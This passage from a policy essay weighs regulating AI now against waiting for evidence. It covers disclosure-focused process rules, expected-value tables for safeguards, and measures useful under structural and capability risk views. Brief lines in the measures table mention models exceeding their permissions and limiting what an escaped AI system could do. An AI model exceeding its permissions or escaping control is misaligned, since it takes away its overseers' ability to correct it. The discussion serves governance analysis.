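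Waiting can also favour whoever supplies the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses "information capture", in which companies gain control of a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. That history is a reason to ask who is calling for delay, but it doesn't show that AI resembles tobacco. Large studies had already linked smoking to cancer by 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI takeovers.

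The most useful idea from Casper and colleagues is to separate two kinds of rules. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how they do it, often only by requiring disclosure, as nutrition labeling rules do. Not knowing the risks can be a good reason to postpone limits, but it is a reason to require disclosure sooner. They propose 15 measures, nearly all of which would produce information, such as registering frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government AI institute. That September Newsom signed a narrower California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

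Critics say these duties would burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this, and that if the information persuades legislators to go further, it will have served its purpose. A small company may find the paperwork harder than they suggest, unless the duties apply only above some threshold of cost or computing power. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds too, but because they think thresholds may be the only workable stand-in for risk until governments can evaluate AI systems well. They consider the burden of a little unnecessary paperwork negligible.

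Governments can also decide in advance what evidence would make them act. According to a statement carried by the news agency AAP when the international report was launched, the report discusses "if-then" commitments, under which a developer adopts a specific safeguard if a model reaches a certain level of ability. This works only if the safeguard is ready in time, which it won't be if it takes three years to build and models reach that level in one.

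### What does it cost to wait three years?

Suppose a serious danger has a 20% chance of arriving within three years, a 25% chance of arriving in years four to six, and a 55% chance of arriving later. A safeguard against it takes three years to build. If a government starts now, the safeguard has an 80% chance of being ready in time. If it first waits three years for evidence, the chance falls to 55%.

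This case for starting now assumes that the danger is real and the safeguard is free. Suppose instead that there is only a 10% chance the danger is real, and that if it is, it will do $1 trillion of damage, all of which the safeguard would prevent. A government that starts now prevents $80 billion of damage on average, but has a 90% chance of paying for a safeguard it doesn't need. A government that waits prevents $55 billion on average, but if it learns after three years whether the danger is real, it has only an 8% chance of having to pay for the safeguard.

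| Cost of the safeguard | Average net benefit of starting now | Average net benefit of waiting three years |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $79 billion | $54.9 billion |
| $10 billion | $70 billion | $54.2 billion |
| $40 billion | $40 billion | $51.8 billion |

The two options are equally good at a cost of about $27 billion. If the cost is lower, the government should start now, even though it will probably waste the money.

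The example assumes that three years will settle the question, which favors waiting. If Ord is right that the uncertainty will last, the government will face the same decision later with less time left. But the example also assumes that an early safeguard will fit the danger, which favors starting now. If nearsightedness means the safeguard has a one-in-three chance of being useless, starting now prevents only about $53 billion of damage on average, and waiting is the better choice even when the safeguard costs $1 billion.

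For an expensive safeguard, it may be best to spend a little now so that the rest can be done quickly if needed. Suppose the government spends $2 billion of the $40 billion now on design, staff and better measurements, so that it could finish the rest within a year. If the evidence after three years shows that the danger is real, the safeguard will be ready by the end of year four. That is early enough for about 72% of possible arrival dates, if the risk is spread evenly over years four to six. The average net benefit is about $67 billion, more than either of the other options. Casper and colleagues' process rules are mostly preparation of this kind, and so is acquiring skills and influence early, as Ord proposes.

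### Measures that serve both views

Some precautions are worth taking whichever danger is greater, and others help with one danger while making the other worse:

| Measure | On the structural view | On the capability view |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and near misses, including military ones | Helps: shows where officials trust AI too much | Helps: shows where models exceed their permissions |
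| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps: exposes misuse by governments and companies | Helps: exposes unsafe models that nobody has released |
| More secure software and backup systems for power and hospitals | Helps: limits what hostile states can do | Helps: limits what an escaped system can do |
| Rules that apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power | Helps little: a cheap model can still choose the wrong target | Helps: covers the models most likely to have new abilities |
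| Export controls on advanced chips | May harm: deepens mistrust between rivals | May help: gives the leading country time for safety work |
| Frontier AI in the hands of a few closely guarded organisations | Harms: concentrates power | Helps: makes models easier to inspect and harder to steal |
| Monitoring AI users to catch people who are making weapons | May harm: gives governments a tool for surveillance | Helps: stops some catastrophic misuse |

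The international report also favours defences that are useful whichever danger comes first. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it concludes that societies will need several layers of safeguards, better detection tools and stronger institutions. For example, a hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better off whether the attacker is a foreign army, a criminal or an AI system.

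Casper and colleagues call their 15 measures "risk-agnostic", but nearly all of them apply to developers. If a military analyst believes a chatbot's false claim about a ship's cargo, the developer might not report the mistake. The European Union's AI Act contains many of these measures but exempts military uses. For the measures to serve the structural view equally well, governments would have to report on their own use of AI, at least to a legislature or an inspector general.

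The conflict over export controls depends partly on timing. If dangerous AI arrives in 2028, the controls may preserve an American lead that allows for caution. Ord points out that if it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry, with the controls as an incentive, and may even have pulled ahead. A government that doesn't know which date to expect could still use the controls, but it would be unwise to base its safety plans on a lead that the controls might eventually destroy.
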